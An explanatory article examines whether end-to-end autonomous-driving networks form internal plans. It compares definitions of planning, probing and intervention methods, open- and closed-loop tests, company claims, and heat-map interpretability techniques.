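# Do End-to-End Driving Networks Form a Plan? What Their Intermediate Outputs and Hidden Layers Show

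## What is an end-to-end driving network, and what would count as a plan inside it?

An end-to-end driving network is a driving system trained as a whole, from sensor input to driving output. When its steering or intended path differs from the example it should match, training adjusts every part of the system to reduce the error, back to the layers that first receive the camera images. In the older alternative, the modular pipeline, engineers build separate parts for perception, prediction, planning and control and join them through hand-defined interfaces. The plan then has a known location, because one module produces it and passes it to the next. An end-to-end network need not have any such place, and people who ask whether it plans often mean different things.

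### Two designs at one junction

Suppose a car is approaching a junction at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a stop line 45 metres ahead and a pedestrian on the kerb. In a modular pipeline, the perception software turns the camera images into a list that gives the distance to the stop line and the pedestrian's position and speed. A prediction module uses the list to estimate where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses the list and the prediction to compute a trajectory, a sequence of future positions with times, that ends at the line. A controller works out the steering and braking needed to follow it. If the car overshoots the line, an engineer can check the list to see whether perception missed the line or the planner planned to brake too late.

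A modular system can lose information when one part passes its output to the next. If the pedestrian is looking at her phone but the list has fields only for position and velocity, that fact never reaches the planner, even if the image showed it clearly. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, adds that the parts have different targets. Engineers tune a detector for average precision and a planner for safety and comfort, so improving the detector may not improve the driving. Errors can also compound from one part to the next.

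In the end-to-end design, the same images enter one network, whose stages pass along large arrays of numbers. Nobody has fixed in advance what these numbers mean. Chen and colleagues define such a system as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and produces a plan, control actions, or both. "Differentiable" means that one can calculate how a small change in any internal number would change the output, and training depends on this calculation.

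Under this definition, an end-to-end network can still have a good deal of internal structure. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many influential networks contain object lists, lane maps or grids of occupied space, and count as end-to-end because training couples these parts to the final driving behaviour. They also distinguish two uses of these intermediate outputs. Some serve only as additional training targets, and engineers can remove them before the car drives. Others remain visible while it drives, but even these can be auxiliary outputs, which are predictions made alongside the driving output that don't feed into it.

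### Hidden layers, activations and gradients

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes the first well-known end-to-end driving network, which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its input was 1,217 numbers: the brightness values of a coarse camera image, the readings of a laser range finder, and one number for whether the road had just been lighter or darker than its surroundings. Each of 29 hidden units multiplied every input by a separate weight, added the products and passed the sum through a fixed curve. The result is the unit's activation. Together the 29 units form a hidden layer, called hidden because its numbers are neither the input nor the output. Another 45 units, each standing for one curvature of turn from sharp left to sharp right, combined the 29 activations in the same way. The van took the curvature whose unit had the highest activation.

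Training sets the network's weights using gradients, which measure how much the output error would grow or shrink if each weight rose slightly. Back-propagation, the standard method, computes these gradients from the output backwards through the hidden layer to the connections from the camera. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This correction stops at the interfaces in a modular pipeline, but in an end-to-end network it reaches every layer. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, has described gradients that flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", as quoted in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

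Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct turn. After 40 passes through them, the network came within two units of the right curvature on about 90% of new simulated images, and it drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. Nobody had specified what the hidden units should respond to. A typical hidden unit became a filter for the left edge of the road when the training roads varied in width, but the units matched whole roads when the width was fixed. Pomerleau could find this out by looking at the weights, which is feasible with 29 hidden units.

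Two details of ALVINN bear on the question of plans. First, in training, the correct turn was the curvature that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. A future position therefore shaped every weight, although the network produced only a curvature for the present moment. Second, at a fork the network could favour two widely different directions at once, so the direction it output often swung between the branches. Nothing in the design recorded which branch the network had favoured a moment before. Pomerleau listed planning a path around obstacles among future extensions.

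### From one steering number to present systems

NVIDIA, the chip company, revived the idea with modern hardware. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network with about 250,000 weights on some 72 hours of human driving. The network took an image from one front camera and output a single number, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car goes straight. To teach it to recover from mistakes, they added images showing the car off-centre or at an angle, each paired with a steering value that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. They intended the last three layers to act as a controller, but noted that end-to-end training makes it impossible to cleanly separate the layers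 that extract features from those that steer. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (2017), an NVIDIA study of what in the image influenced the steering, repeats the point.

A network that copies human steering from images alone has a problem at junctions, where the same view can require a left or right turn depending on the route. Guan and colleagues describe how researchers addressed this in 2018 by adding a navigation command to the input, and how later work moved from steering values to richer outputs. They treat UniAD, a 2023 network, as a turning point because its detection, tracking, mapping and prediction were arranged around the planning objective and trained to serve it.

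Commercial systems followed. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture only a few years ago, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, and Waymo has published a research model, EMMA, that maps camera data directly to trajectories, objects and road elements. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design in which training signals run through the whole model, the model also produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer verifies its trajectories. A Waymo vice president warned in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks.

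### What comes out of the network

The simplest output is the next action. In a February 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said that Tesla's network takes in roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, and outputs two actions for the next time step: the steering angle, and the acceleration or braking. Such a network needs little further machinery to control the car. But Chen and colleagues observe that separate predictions at successive steps can produce abrupt manoeuvres, and that the network becomes specialised to the dynamics of one vehicle. The output is also hard to check, because a steering angle for a single instant can't be laid over a map to see whether it leads into the kerb.

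*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why NVIDIA stopped using steering angles as its network's output. The path a car takes at a given steering angle depends on the car and the road surface, the current angle gives no information about the car's likely course, and a system that outputs only this angle is hard to combine with obstacle detection. The newer network, PilotNet, produced a path of 100 points spaced one metre apart, and an independent controller guided the car along it. The points had no times attached, so the path specified where the car should go but not when it should reach each point.

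A single trajectory, usually with times attached, is now the most common output in research. Software can check it for collisions or for leaving the road before the car moves. But when two different actions are both good, the network may output a compromise between them. At an unprotected turn, for example, a driver may wait or go, and a network trained to imitate recorded drivers may produce a trajectory that rolls halfway into the junction.

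That is one reason to build networks that score many candidate trajectories. In the version Chen and colleagues describe, an algorithm draws candidates from a fixed library of expert trajectories or generates them from a model of how a car can move. The network scores each candidate, and the car follows the one with the best score. During training, the expert's own trajectory has to score better than the rest by a margin. Networks can produce these scores in different ways. In Guan and colleagues' survey, for example, VADv2 assigns probabilities to possible actions, while WoTE predicts how the scene will develop and uses the prediction to evaluate each candidate. The 2020 PilotNet fits this design only in part, because it produced seven paths at once, including "keep the lane" and "take the exit on the right", but an external navigation system chose among them.

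### Four things people mean by "plan"

In the loosest sense, a plan is any trajectory that the network outputs, so looking at the outputs is enough to establish that a network has one. This standard is weak, partly because the trajectory may be an auxiliary output that the car never follows. It may also require no choice about how to drive. PilotNet's training target was the centreline of the lane, as marked by human labellers, so its "desired trajectory" was to that extent a description of the road. Tesla's case is less clear. Elluswamy showed a clip in which a "planned velocity" dropped before a crash happened ahead, yet the output he described consists of next-step actions. The velocity curve alone does not show whether it governs the braking or only accompanies it.

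In a more demanding sense, a network has a decodable plan if researchers can read the car's future path more accurately from the hidden activations than from the raw input. They usually test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations. The comparison with the raw input is needed because a probe given only the speedometer reading can predict that a car going straight at 15 metres per second will probably be about 15 metres further on in one second. A network that simply extends the present speed and heading into the future therefore outputs a trajectory without having a decodable plan, since the path is just as easy to get from the input as from its activations. A network that outputs only steering and braking can still have a decodable plan, if its activations reveal where the car will be in three seconds better than the input does.

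Information can be present in a network and have no effect on what it does. A network might compute a future path for a display in the cabin while its steering output draws on other activations. The next sense, the causally used plan, therefore requires an intervention. Researchers alter the activations that encode the path, for instance from "straight on" to "left", and check whether the driving output changes to match. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, altered the network's internal features for another vehicle and found that the decoded path of the ego vehicle (the car that the network drives) often moved in response. This ties a prediction about traffic to a decodable plan, but the experiment did not measure steering or braking, so it leaves open whether they follow the decoded path.

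The strictest sense of "plan" comes from research on game-playing agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. By their definition, an agent performs decision-time planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A driving network that met this definition would represent possible futures and adapt its choice to their predicted consequences. Besides the causal evidence, showing this would require signs of evaluation, such as an internal path that the network drops or revises once it predicts that the path leads to a collision. Jeon and colleagues use a related but narrower criterion for driving, which is whether the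 ego plan adapts when the predictions about other vehicles change.

A network could have a causally used plan and still do no decision-time planning. It might match the present view to a familiar kind of junction, produce the usual path for it and steer by that path, without considering any alternative. A list of scored candidates doesn't guarantee planning in the strict sense either. If the score measures only how closely a candidate resembles what human drivers tend to do, the network has compared options without predicting their outcomes. A design such as WoTE's, which scores candidates by predicted futures, comes much closer by construction, though one would still want to check that the predictions affect the choice.

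### A smooth stop without a future in it

Return to the car at 15 metres per second, 45 metres from the line, and leave the pedestrian out. Consider a rule that looks at two quantities, the current speed *v* and the remaining distance *d*, and brakes at *v*²/2*d*. At the start this gives 225/90, or 2.5 m/s². As the car slows, speed and distance both shrink, but the braking that the formula gives stays the same:

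| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to the line (m) | Braking, *v*²/2*d* (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 45 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

At constant braking *a*, the square of the speed falls by 2*a* for every metre travelled. If *v*² = 2*ad* holds at the start, it keeps holding all the way, and the car stops exactly at the line after six seconds. (At the line itself the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and a real controller would just hold the brake.) A passenger would feel one even, well-judged stop that began 45 metres out, but the rule never represents where the car will be a second later.

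If a planner replaces the rule, it computes the whole stop in advance, with the car 13.75 metres along after one second, 25 after two, 33.75 after three, 40 after four, 43.75 after five and 45 after six. A controller then tracks these positions. The braking is again 2.5 m/s² throughout, so the two cars look identical from the road and in a recording of the pedals.

Disturbing the car may not reveal whether it is following the rule or a plan. Suppose a slippery patch leaves it at 11 m/s instead of 10 when 20 metres remain. The rule brakes at 11²/(2 × 20), or about 3 m/s². A planner that kept to its original timetable would respond differently, because it would try to return to the positions it had planned. But a planner that produces a new path ten times a second, which is a sensible design, would brake just as the rule does.

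The foresight behind the rule belongs to whoever derived the formula with a stop at the line in mind. The same is true of ALVINN's seven-metre target and the two-second recovery in NVIDIA's training data. A network that learns from human braking can likewise reproduce the results of human anticipation by reacting to speed and distance.

Careless probing could also mislead in this example. A network that carries out the rule from camera images must first work out the distance to the line. A probe given the activation that encodes this distance, along with the speed, could estimate the car's position two seconds ahead far better than a probe on the pixels could, even though the network stores no future position. An intervention could mislead in the same way. Changing the stored distance from 45 to 60 metres would lengthen the decoded path and ease the braking to about 1.9 m/s², just as if a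 plan had changed. To show that the network represents a path, an experiment would need to rule out such simpler quantities, for example by altering the path while keeping the encoded speed and distance the same.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Researchers grade driving networks in two main ways. One, the open-loop test, feeds the network recorded sensor data and compares its output with what the human driver did next. The output never moves the car or changes what the network sees next. Such tests are inexpensive to run and use real traffic, but they can mark good driving as bad. Suppose the recorded driver coasted for one second before the same stop line and then braked at 3.75 m/s². That driver also stops at the line, after five seconds, but at the three-second mark the two cars are 3.75 metres apart, and an open-loop score counts that gap as error. Chen and colleagues give the example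 of merging into a turning lane, where going now and going later may both be fine, but the test penalises whichever one the recording lacks.

Open-loop scores can also overstate how well a network drives. Guan and colleagues warn that a network may score well by using ego status, the car's own speed and recent motion, as a shortcut, because in most recordings the car keeps moving much as it did before. Open-loop tests also never measure recovery, since even if a network would have drifted towards the kerb, the next image it receives still comes from the middle of the lane.

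In a closed-loop test, the network's outputs move the car, in a simulator or on a road, and so change what the network receives next. NVIDIA's 2016 simulator used recorded video. It took the network's steering command, computed the car's new position, shifted the next frame to match that position, and repeated. When the simulated car strayed more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted a human intervention and put it back. The score was the percentage of time without intervention, with each intervention counted as six seconds, so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. Shifting the frames distorts the image, however, and Bojarski and colleagues worried in 2020 that their network could learn to steer by the distortions instead of by the road. They also report a case where tuning for better simulation results made the real car drive worse.

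Closed-loop tests are clearly the better of the two for judging how well a car drives, but they can't always distinguish a network that plans from one that doesn't. In the stop-line example, the braking rule and the planner would get exactly the same score. The problem also arises outside toy cases. Jeon and colleagues note that a simple rule, such as finding the vehicle ahead and following it at a safe distance, works in most scenes but fails badly in the rare ones where it is unsafe. Harder scenes do help expose such rules, and if a network drives into a blocked lane when a free one is open, its planning, if it has any, did not work there. Success is harder to interpret. The Sokoban network played better when it had extra computation before each move, as one would expect of an agent that plans. Bush and colleagues still treated this as incomplete evidence, because learned heuristics might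 produce the same improvement, and went on to examine the network's activations.

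## Why do developers and researchers disagree about whether a plan is there?

In public, companies working on end-to-end driving mostly disagree about how much of a network engineers should be able to inspect, how much data it needs, and how anyone could show that it is safe. Whether the network looks ahead comes up mostly in passing, or in research papers by people who want to add foresight that they think current networks lack. "Plan" also has several meanings, so two people can describe the same network in opposite terms.

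### What Tesla and Waymo claim

In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy said that Tesla's network, which turns sensor data into the next action, no longer explicitly perceives vehicles or road boundaries. That perception can be implicit, or engineers can train the network to predict vehicles and road boundaries as auxiliary outputs. They can also prompt it for three-dimensional occupancy, traffic lights or an explanation in plain language. But he said that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", though the other outputs can help the network learn the right actions.

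Elluswamy did not say in that talk whether the network has a plan. He came closer in February 2026, when he said that reasoning about where other vehicles are and how they will move "can be implicit". Engineers can add such reasoning as an extra output during training and remove that output when the car drives. If he is right, forecasts of traffic affect the driving without appearing in any output. This is a claim about the hidden layers, but he supported it with demonstrations of what the network can display, which are weaker evidence than measurements of the layers themselves.

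Waymo also trains its system end to end, but it keeps more of the system visible. Two networks, one for fast sensor processing and one for slower reasoning about unusual scenes, feed a third called the World Decoder. The decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Waymo includes explicit objects and road elements partly so that software can check them while the car is driving. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* criticised "pure" end-to-end systems, which take in raw pixels and directly output steering commands. The post said such systems risk "black box failures" because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions.

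This criticism is about what engineers can see, and Waymo does not say there that a rival's network has no plan. Waymo doesn't reject end-to-end training either. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a training strategy, not an architecture. In academic surveys, Chen and colleagues likewise deny that an end-to-end system has to be a single black box, and Guan and colleagues call the term "overloaded" because it covers very different designs. So when one side calls end-to-end networks opaque and the other disagrees, they may have different networks in mind.

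### Researchers who call the networks reactive

Academic researchers are the ones who directly deny that current networks look ahead. *See Tomorrow, Act Today* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls existing end-to-end planners "fundamentally reactive" because they decide from the past and present without imagining what will happen. *ProDrive* (Fu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of three well-known research networks, UniAD, PARA-Drive and VADv2. *DriveFuture* (2026) makes a milder claim, that most systems take the future into account only at the output, when they generate or score candidate trajectories.

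Both groups argue from the networks' design. Fu and colleagues use "reactive" to mean that these networks do not explicitly model how the surroundings would change in response to the car's own actions. The word can't mean that nothing in the network concerns the future, because UniAD has a part that predicts how other road users will move. It is reasonable to want a planner to model the effects of its actions, but a network that doesn't can still hold a forecast of the traffic, or a path for the car, in its hidden layers.

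Both groups propose a world model as a remedy, meaning a network that predicts how a scene will develop. In ForeSight, built by Zhang and colleagues, a pretrained world model uses the current camera image to generate features of future frames. The planner uses these features and the present scene to produce a trajectory. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second trajectories for safety, progress and comfort, the score rose from 86.8 without the world model to 89.3 with the full system. Adding the predicted frames alone raised it only to 87.1, and the rest of the gain came with components that filter the predictions and relate them to the steps of the trajectory.

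This is decent evidence that predicted futures can help, but only weak evidence that other networks lack foresight. In the same comparison, two planners without a world model scored higher, at 90.3 and 90.8. Zhang and colleagues point out that one has a stronger image network and the other uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, if planners had to predict futures explicitly to anticipate well, one would expect those that do to have a bigger advantage. NAVSIM also isn't well suited to the question, because its other traffic doesn't respond to the car.

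ForeSight would not count as a planner in the strict sense of decision-time planning. In these tests it generated its future from the current frame alone, so it never compared the results of braking and driving on. ProDrive comes nearer, because it proposes several trajectories, predicts a future map of the scene for each, scores the results for collisions, progress and similarity to expert driving, and picks the best. But Fu and colleagues build the future maps used in training by drawing the car at its proposed position on the future scene. The other vehicles appear where they were in the data, so these maps contain no examples of another driver braking because the car pulled out.

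### Wayve and comma.ai

Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, comes closest to claiming that good driving requires something like an internal plan. In a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that human-like driving takes "the ability to predict and reason about other folks around you". He said that Wayve deliberately trains its networks to reason, and that a world model is a good way to express reasoning about the physical world. He cited two examples of what he called emergent behaviour as evidence. He said that a car at a turn with a blocked view edged forward until it could see, then completed the turn, and that Wayve's cars slow down in London fog.

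Careful human drivers do both, and a network trained on their driving could learn these habits without predicting anything. Comparing the network with an otherwise identical one trained without the world model would help show whether the world model was responsible, but Kendall did not describe such a comparison.

He also said that with unlimited training data, Wayve's current approach would reach full autonomy, but that the result would be "really just a lookup data table", which is neither economically nor technically feasible. A lookup table stores the right action for every situation and retrieves it without planning. If such a table could drive well in principle, good driving does not prove that a plan exists.

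The remaining argument is based on limited size. A real network can't store every situation, so it has to find regularities that cover many of them, and predicting where things will go is a very useful way to do that. This seems a good reason to expect some predictive structure inside a capable network, but it doesn't establish which structure. The braking rule for the stop line is also a compact regularity, and it contains no future positions.

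comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance device, uses the word "plan" in its design. Harald Schäfer, the head of its autonomy team, writes in *Autonomy* that the company's openpilot software learned to output human-like trajectories, which low-level controllers then try to achieve. He says nobody trained it to stay between lane lines or follow any particular rule. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a newer version learns in a world model, which simulates driving by generating video of the road. One component of the world model, the "Plan Head", predicts the trajectory that the driving network should output.

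The Plan Head is therefore part of the teacher. It learned from recorded human paths, which don't by themselves show how to recover from a mistake. The team solved this by also giving the world model the state of the scene at a later moment. If the simulated car is half a metre too far left, the Plan Head can produce a path back to where the car should end up. The driving network has to match this path without seeing the later state. As with ALVINN's target seven metres ahead, some of the foresight comes from the training signal, and the network may reproduce it by planning or by a simpler rule.

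### The argument from lossy interfaces

Elluswamy's main argument against modular systems is that the interface between perception and planning loses information. He showed a Tesla waiting for the last of several chickens to cross a road, and another backing up and going around some geese that were standing still. He said in the later talk that the birds' leg movements reveal whether they mean to cross, and that nobody wants to build a "chicken leg detector" to pass this cue to the planner. He also argued that some value judgments are very hard to write in code, such as how bad a puddle is compared with the risk of the oncoming lane. A car may do best to move into that lane to avoid the puddle if the view is clear.

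Tesla used to describe such an interface more favourably. In *Tesla AI day 2021*, Andrej Karpathy, who then led the Autopilot vision team, presented the company's "vector space" as a three-dimensional representation of everything needed for driving.

The argument is convincing, and Waymo accepts much of it. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI that no list of variables is sufficient for good driving, and the parts of Waymo's system exchange learned arrays of numbers as well as objects. But the argument is only about what information reaches the planner, and it doesn't show whether the network has one. A network could receive every detail of the chickens' legs and use them to compare two possible futures, or it could have just learned to wait when legs move that way. Similarly, the point about values is a reason to learn from examples how bad a puddle is, instead of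 specifying it by hand, but a network could still use what it learned to evaluate predicted outcomes.

Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, defends the lossy interface. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), in *Autonomous decisions*, concede that a "sensing state", their term for an explicit description of the road and its users, can't capture reality in full, but argue that it lets the system learn from far fewer examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, had already shown theoretically that end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples in some cases.

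Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a rare farm vehicle. Cameras often record one at the roadside but seldom directly ahead, where it affects the driving. A network that learns only from driving actions learns almost nothing from the roadside sightings, but one that must also report objects learns from all of them. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz suspect that Tesla's network has an object output for this reason, and not only to inform the driver. Elluswamy's remark that auxiliary outputs help the network find the right actions fits that guess, so the two companies disagree less on this point than their slogans suggest.

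They also give a calculation that depends on whether the network plans, though they don't say so. Suppose 1,000 rare situations cause failures, each with a probability of one in a billion per hour of driving. A million cars that each drive an hour a day will together meet about one such situation daily. They estimate that fixing 900 of the situations, which would make failures ten times rarer, would take about three years. (On these assumptions it would take more than six, because failures become less frequent as situations are fixed.) The calculation assumes that each situation needs its own fix. A network that worked out the consequences of its actions might handle many of them with the same mechanism, in which case the estimate would be far too pessimistic.

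### The spinning car

Elluswamy's best evidence of foresight is a clip from a motorway. A car ahead of the Tesla loses control, hits the barrier and bounces back towards the Tesla's lane. The Tesla starts braking before the impact, at roughly 4 m/s², much harder than the smooth stop at 2.5 m/s² described earlier. At that point, the other car could still appear to be changing lanes. Elluswamy concluded that the network must have modelled a "second order effect", since the other car was not yet on course to hit the Tesla. In his February talk he explained the reasoning he had in mind: the car is turning faster than a lane change requires, so it may crash and then end up in our path, and we must brake now.

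The clip rules out the possibility that the network waits to brake until something enters its lane, but it doesn't establish that the network represented the chain of events. A network that had learned to brake hard whenever a vehicle ahead rotates abnormally would have braked at the same moment. Tesla's training method makes this a serious possibility. Elluswamy said that the company searches its fleet's driving for rare and dangerous events and trains on them, and that such early braking is only possible with a great deal of data covering these cases. If drivers in that data braked when they saw a car begin to spin, the network could have learned the response from them without ever representing the bounce.

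Companies also choose which clips to present in their talks, and one clip can't show how often the network brakes hard for a car that wobbles and then recovers. A network that brakes at every wobble would seem to have predicted a crash whenever one happened to follow.

A better test would keep the spin but change its consequences, for instance by having the car spin on the far side of a solid wall between the two carriageways, where it can't come back. A network that predicts the bounce should brake less, while one that responds to the rotation should brake about as hard as before. Tesla can probably run this test, since Elluswamy showed a simulator that can alter one vehicle's motion in a recorded scene and leave the rest unchanged. Even a clear result would concern only the network's forecast for the other car, not whether the network also represents a path for the Tesla.

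### The need to validate

Waymo argues for visible structure on practical grounds. Its onboard safety layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as what Waymo calls a hard backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer can make these checks because the system outputs a trajectory and not just the next steering angle. Dolgov adds that engineers can test the parts separately when they know what each one is supposed to do.

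These are good reasons to build a system that shows its plan, but they aren't evidence of whether a system without a visible plan has a hidden one, since a network can plan well in a form that nobody can read. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, made a factual claim about performance when he told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. The article gives no test results, and the claim is about safety rather than whether these systems form a plan.

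The safety layer does have one consequence for the question of plans. To reject a path because it risks a collision, the layer has to assess what would happen if the car followed it. Waymo's system as a whole therefore does some evaluation of consequences by construction, whatever goes on inside the network that proposes the paths. (The layer is itself partly a learned system, so one could ask how it reaches its verdicts too.)

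Kendall thinks it naive to expect a complex intelligent machine to be so interpretable that one could trace an outcome to a single line of code or other single cause. He also says that hybrids of rules and learning often get the worst of both. He may be right, but finding a causally used plan doesn't require tracing the driving to a single cause. A plan can contribute to the driving even if many other things in the network do too.

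### No planning module, so no plan?

A network can learn to plan even if its designers gave it no planning module. The Sokoban network has no such module, yet Bush and colleagues found plans in its activations that influenced its moves. So researchers may be wrong when they call a network reactive because its diagram has no component for imagining the future.

It is unclear how far the Sokoban result applies to driving. The Sokoban network learned by trial and error in a game where one wrong move can make a level unsolvable, so planning helped it succeed. Many driving networks learn mainly by copying human drivers, and in ordinary traffic they can usually match those drivers just by reacting well. Driving networks also have little time to work through steps of "if I do this, they will do that" before they act, though there might be time for a few. Elluswamy counts predictable response times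 among the advantages of a single network, and he says that detailed reasoning about every decision would take too long.

It is no safer to reason the other way, from a component's name to its function. A "planning head" that has learned to copy recorded paths outputs a plan only in the loosest sense, and its name doesn't show that the network weighed alternatives.

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone could inspect every network, because they are about words:

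| Disagreement | Fact or meaning? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is Waymo's system end-to-end? | Meaning | Saying whether the term refers to training or to architecture |
| Is UniAD reactive? | Mostly meaning | Saying whether a forecast of traffic is enough, or whether the network must predict the effects of its own actions |
| Did Tesla's network foresee the bounce? | Fact | Altered versions of the scene, and interventions on hidden activations |
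| Do imagined futures improve driving? | Fact | Closed-loop tests with responsive traffic, in which only the imagined futures differ |
| Is a pure end-to-end network safe enough? | Fact, but about safety | Crash and failure rates over very long distances |

Commercial interests affect which of these questions the companies talk about. Tesla and Wayve gain from looking radically different from older rivals. Understanding AI notes that investors gave Wayve $1 billion and that optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price, and its writer wonders whether both companies play down the modular parts of their systems. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Waymo wants the industry to adopt safety standards that, as Axios observes, favour a company with its head start. Mobileye argues in *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving* that an end-to-end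 approach is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It sells a system with separate models for sensing, planning and acting, which it promotes in its *Compound AI* (2025). The carmaker GM defends a similar mixture for its cars in its own *Compound AI*. Academic authors have a similar but milder interest, since those who call existing planners reactive are usually presenting a replacement.

None of this makes the claims false, but it is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check. Tesla, Waymo and Wayve control access to the networks in their cars. Openpilot is open source, so independent researchers can examine a system that people use on real roads.

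## What do heat maps of hidden layers show the network using?

Researchers who can read a network's activations often start by drawing a heat map, which colours the parts of the camera image that the network seems to rely on most. The colour might cover a lane line and a parked car but not the sky. Such maps are persuasive because a human driver would look at the same things, but how much they reveal about the network depends on how the colours are calculated.

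### How NVIDIA made its maps

In 2017, PilotNet still turned one camera image into one steering value. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* describes the heat maps that NVIDIA's team made for it. The network has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the layer below. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that are high wherever the filter finds its pattern. Early feature maps are detailed but full of irrelevant edges. Later ones are coarse, and the method assumes that they keep mostly what matters for the output. It combines them as follows:

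1. Average the feature maps in each layer, so that each layer has one grid.
2. Enlarge the last convolutional layer's grid to the size of the grid below it.
3. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next grid down, and continue until the result is the size of the input image.
5. Rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and lay them over the road image.

In an invented example, a lane line scores 0.8 in an early grid and 0.9 in a late one, so the product is 0.72. A crosswalk line that scores 0.8 early but 0.05 late has a product of 0.04 and nearly disappears. In one of NVIDIA's images, the map highlighted the lane lines and the bases of cars but not a crosswalk line. On one road without markings it highlighted the parked cars, and on another it highlighted the grass at the edge. It also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle, although as far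 as the team knew, no vehicle of that kind appeared in the training images.

The method ignores the three layers between the last feature maps and the steering value. *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021) argues that this makes it hard to say that the map shows what contributes to the output. Rewiring those three layers so that the car turned left wherever it used to turn right would not change the map for a given image. *VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory behind the method and also defines a pixel's contribution only up to the last convolutional layer. For speed, its algorithm also leaves out the connection weights and multiplies only activations.

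### Moving the highlighted objects

To test the heat maps, the NVIDIA team took every pixel above a threshold, widened the resulting regions by 30 pixels, and treated the rest of the image as background. They then shifted the highlighted regions, the background or the whole image sideways by various amounts, and measured the median change in steering across 200 images.

Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. The team published these results as curves, without percentages.

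This intervention on the input is good evidence that the steering depends on what lies in the highlighted regions. It doesn't confirm the fine outlines in the pictures, because the team chose the 30-pixel margin by trial and the margin includes a good deal of road around each object. The background is also a weak comparison, because much of it may be sky or plain tarmac, where a shift hardly changes the picture. A mask from an ordinary edge detector would have been a harder comparison, since it might have found the same lane lines without access to the network.

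### Gradient maps and attention maps

A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. In a toy network whose steering value is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels, the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, whatever the image. If the first pixel is black, *a* is zero and the pixel adds nothing to the steering value, but its gradient is still 3. Bojarski and colleagues avoided gradients for this reason. A relevance map instead divides the output value among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until each pixel has a share.

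Researchers calculate these maps after the network has produced its output. An attention map instead displays weights that the network used to produce that output. The network gives each patch of the image a weight and mixes the patches' features in those proportions.

*NEAT* (Chitta, Prakash and Geiger, 2021) presents a network of this kind for the driving simulator CARLA. The network divides the images from three cameras into 192 patches. The system then queries it about a place and a time, such as two metres ahead, five metres to the right and two seconds from now. A small subnetwork uses the query and the plain average of all the patches to compute a weight for each patch, then takes a weighted average. It repeats this once, using the weighted average in place of the plain one, and the second set of weights is the attention map for that query.

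Another subnetwork uses the final average to predict what is at the queried place (road, an obstacle, a red light, a green light or none of these) and the distance and direction from there to where the ego vehicle should be at that time. To drive, the system queries nine points around the vehicle for each of four future moments and averages the answers into a trajectory.

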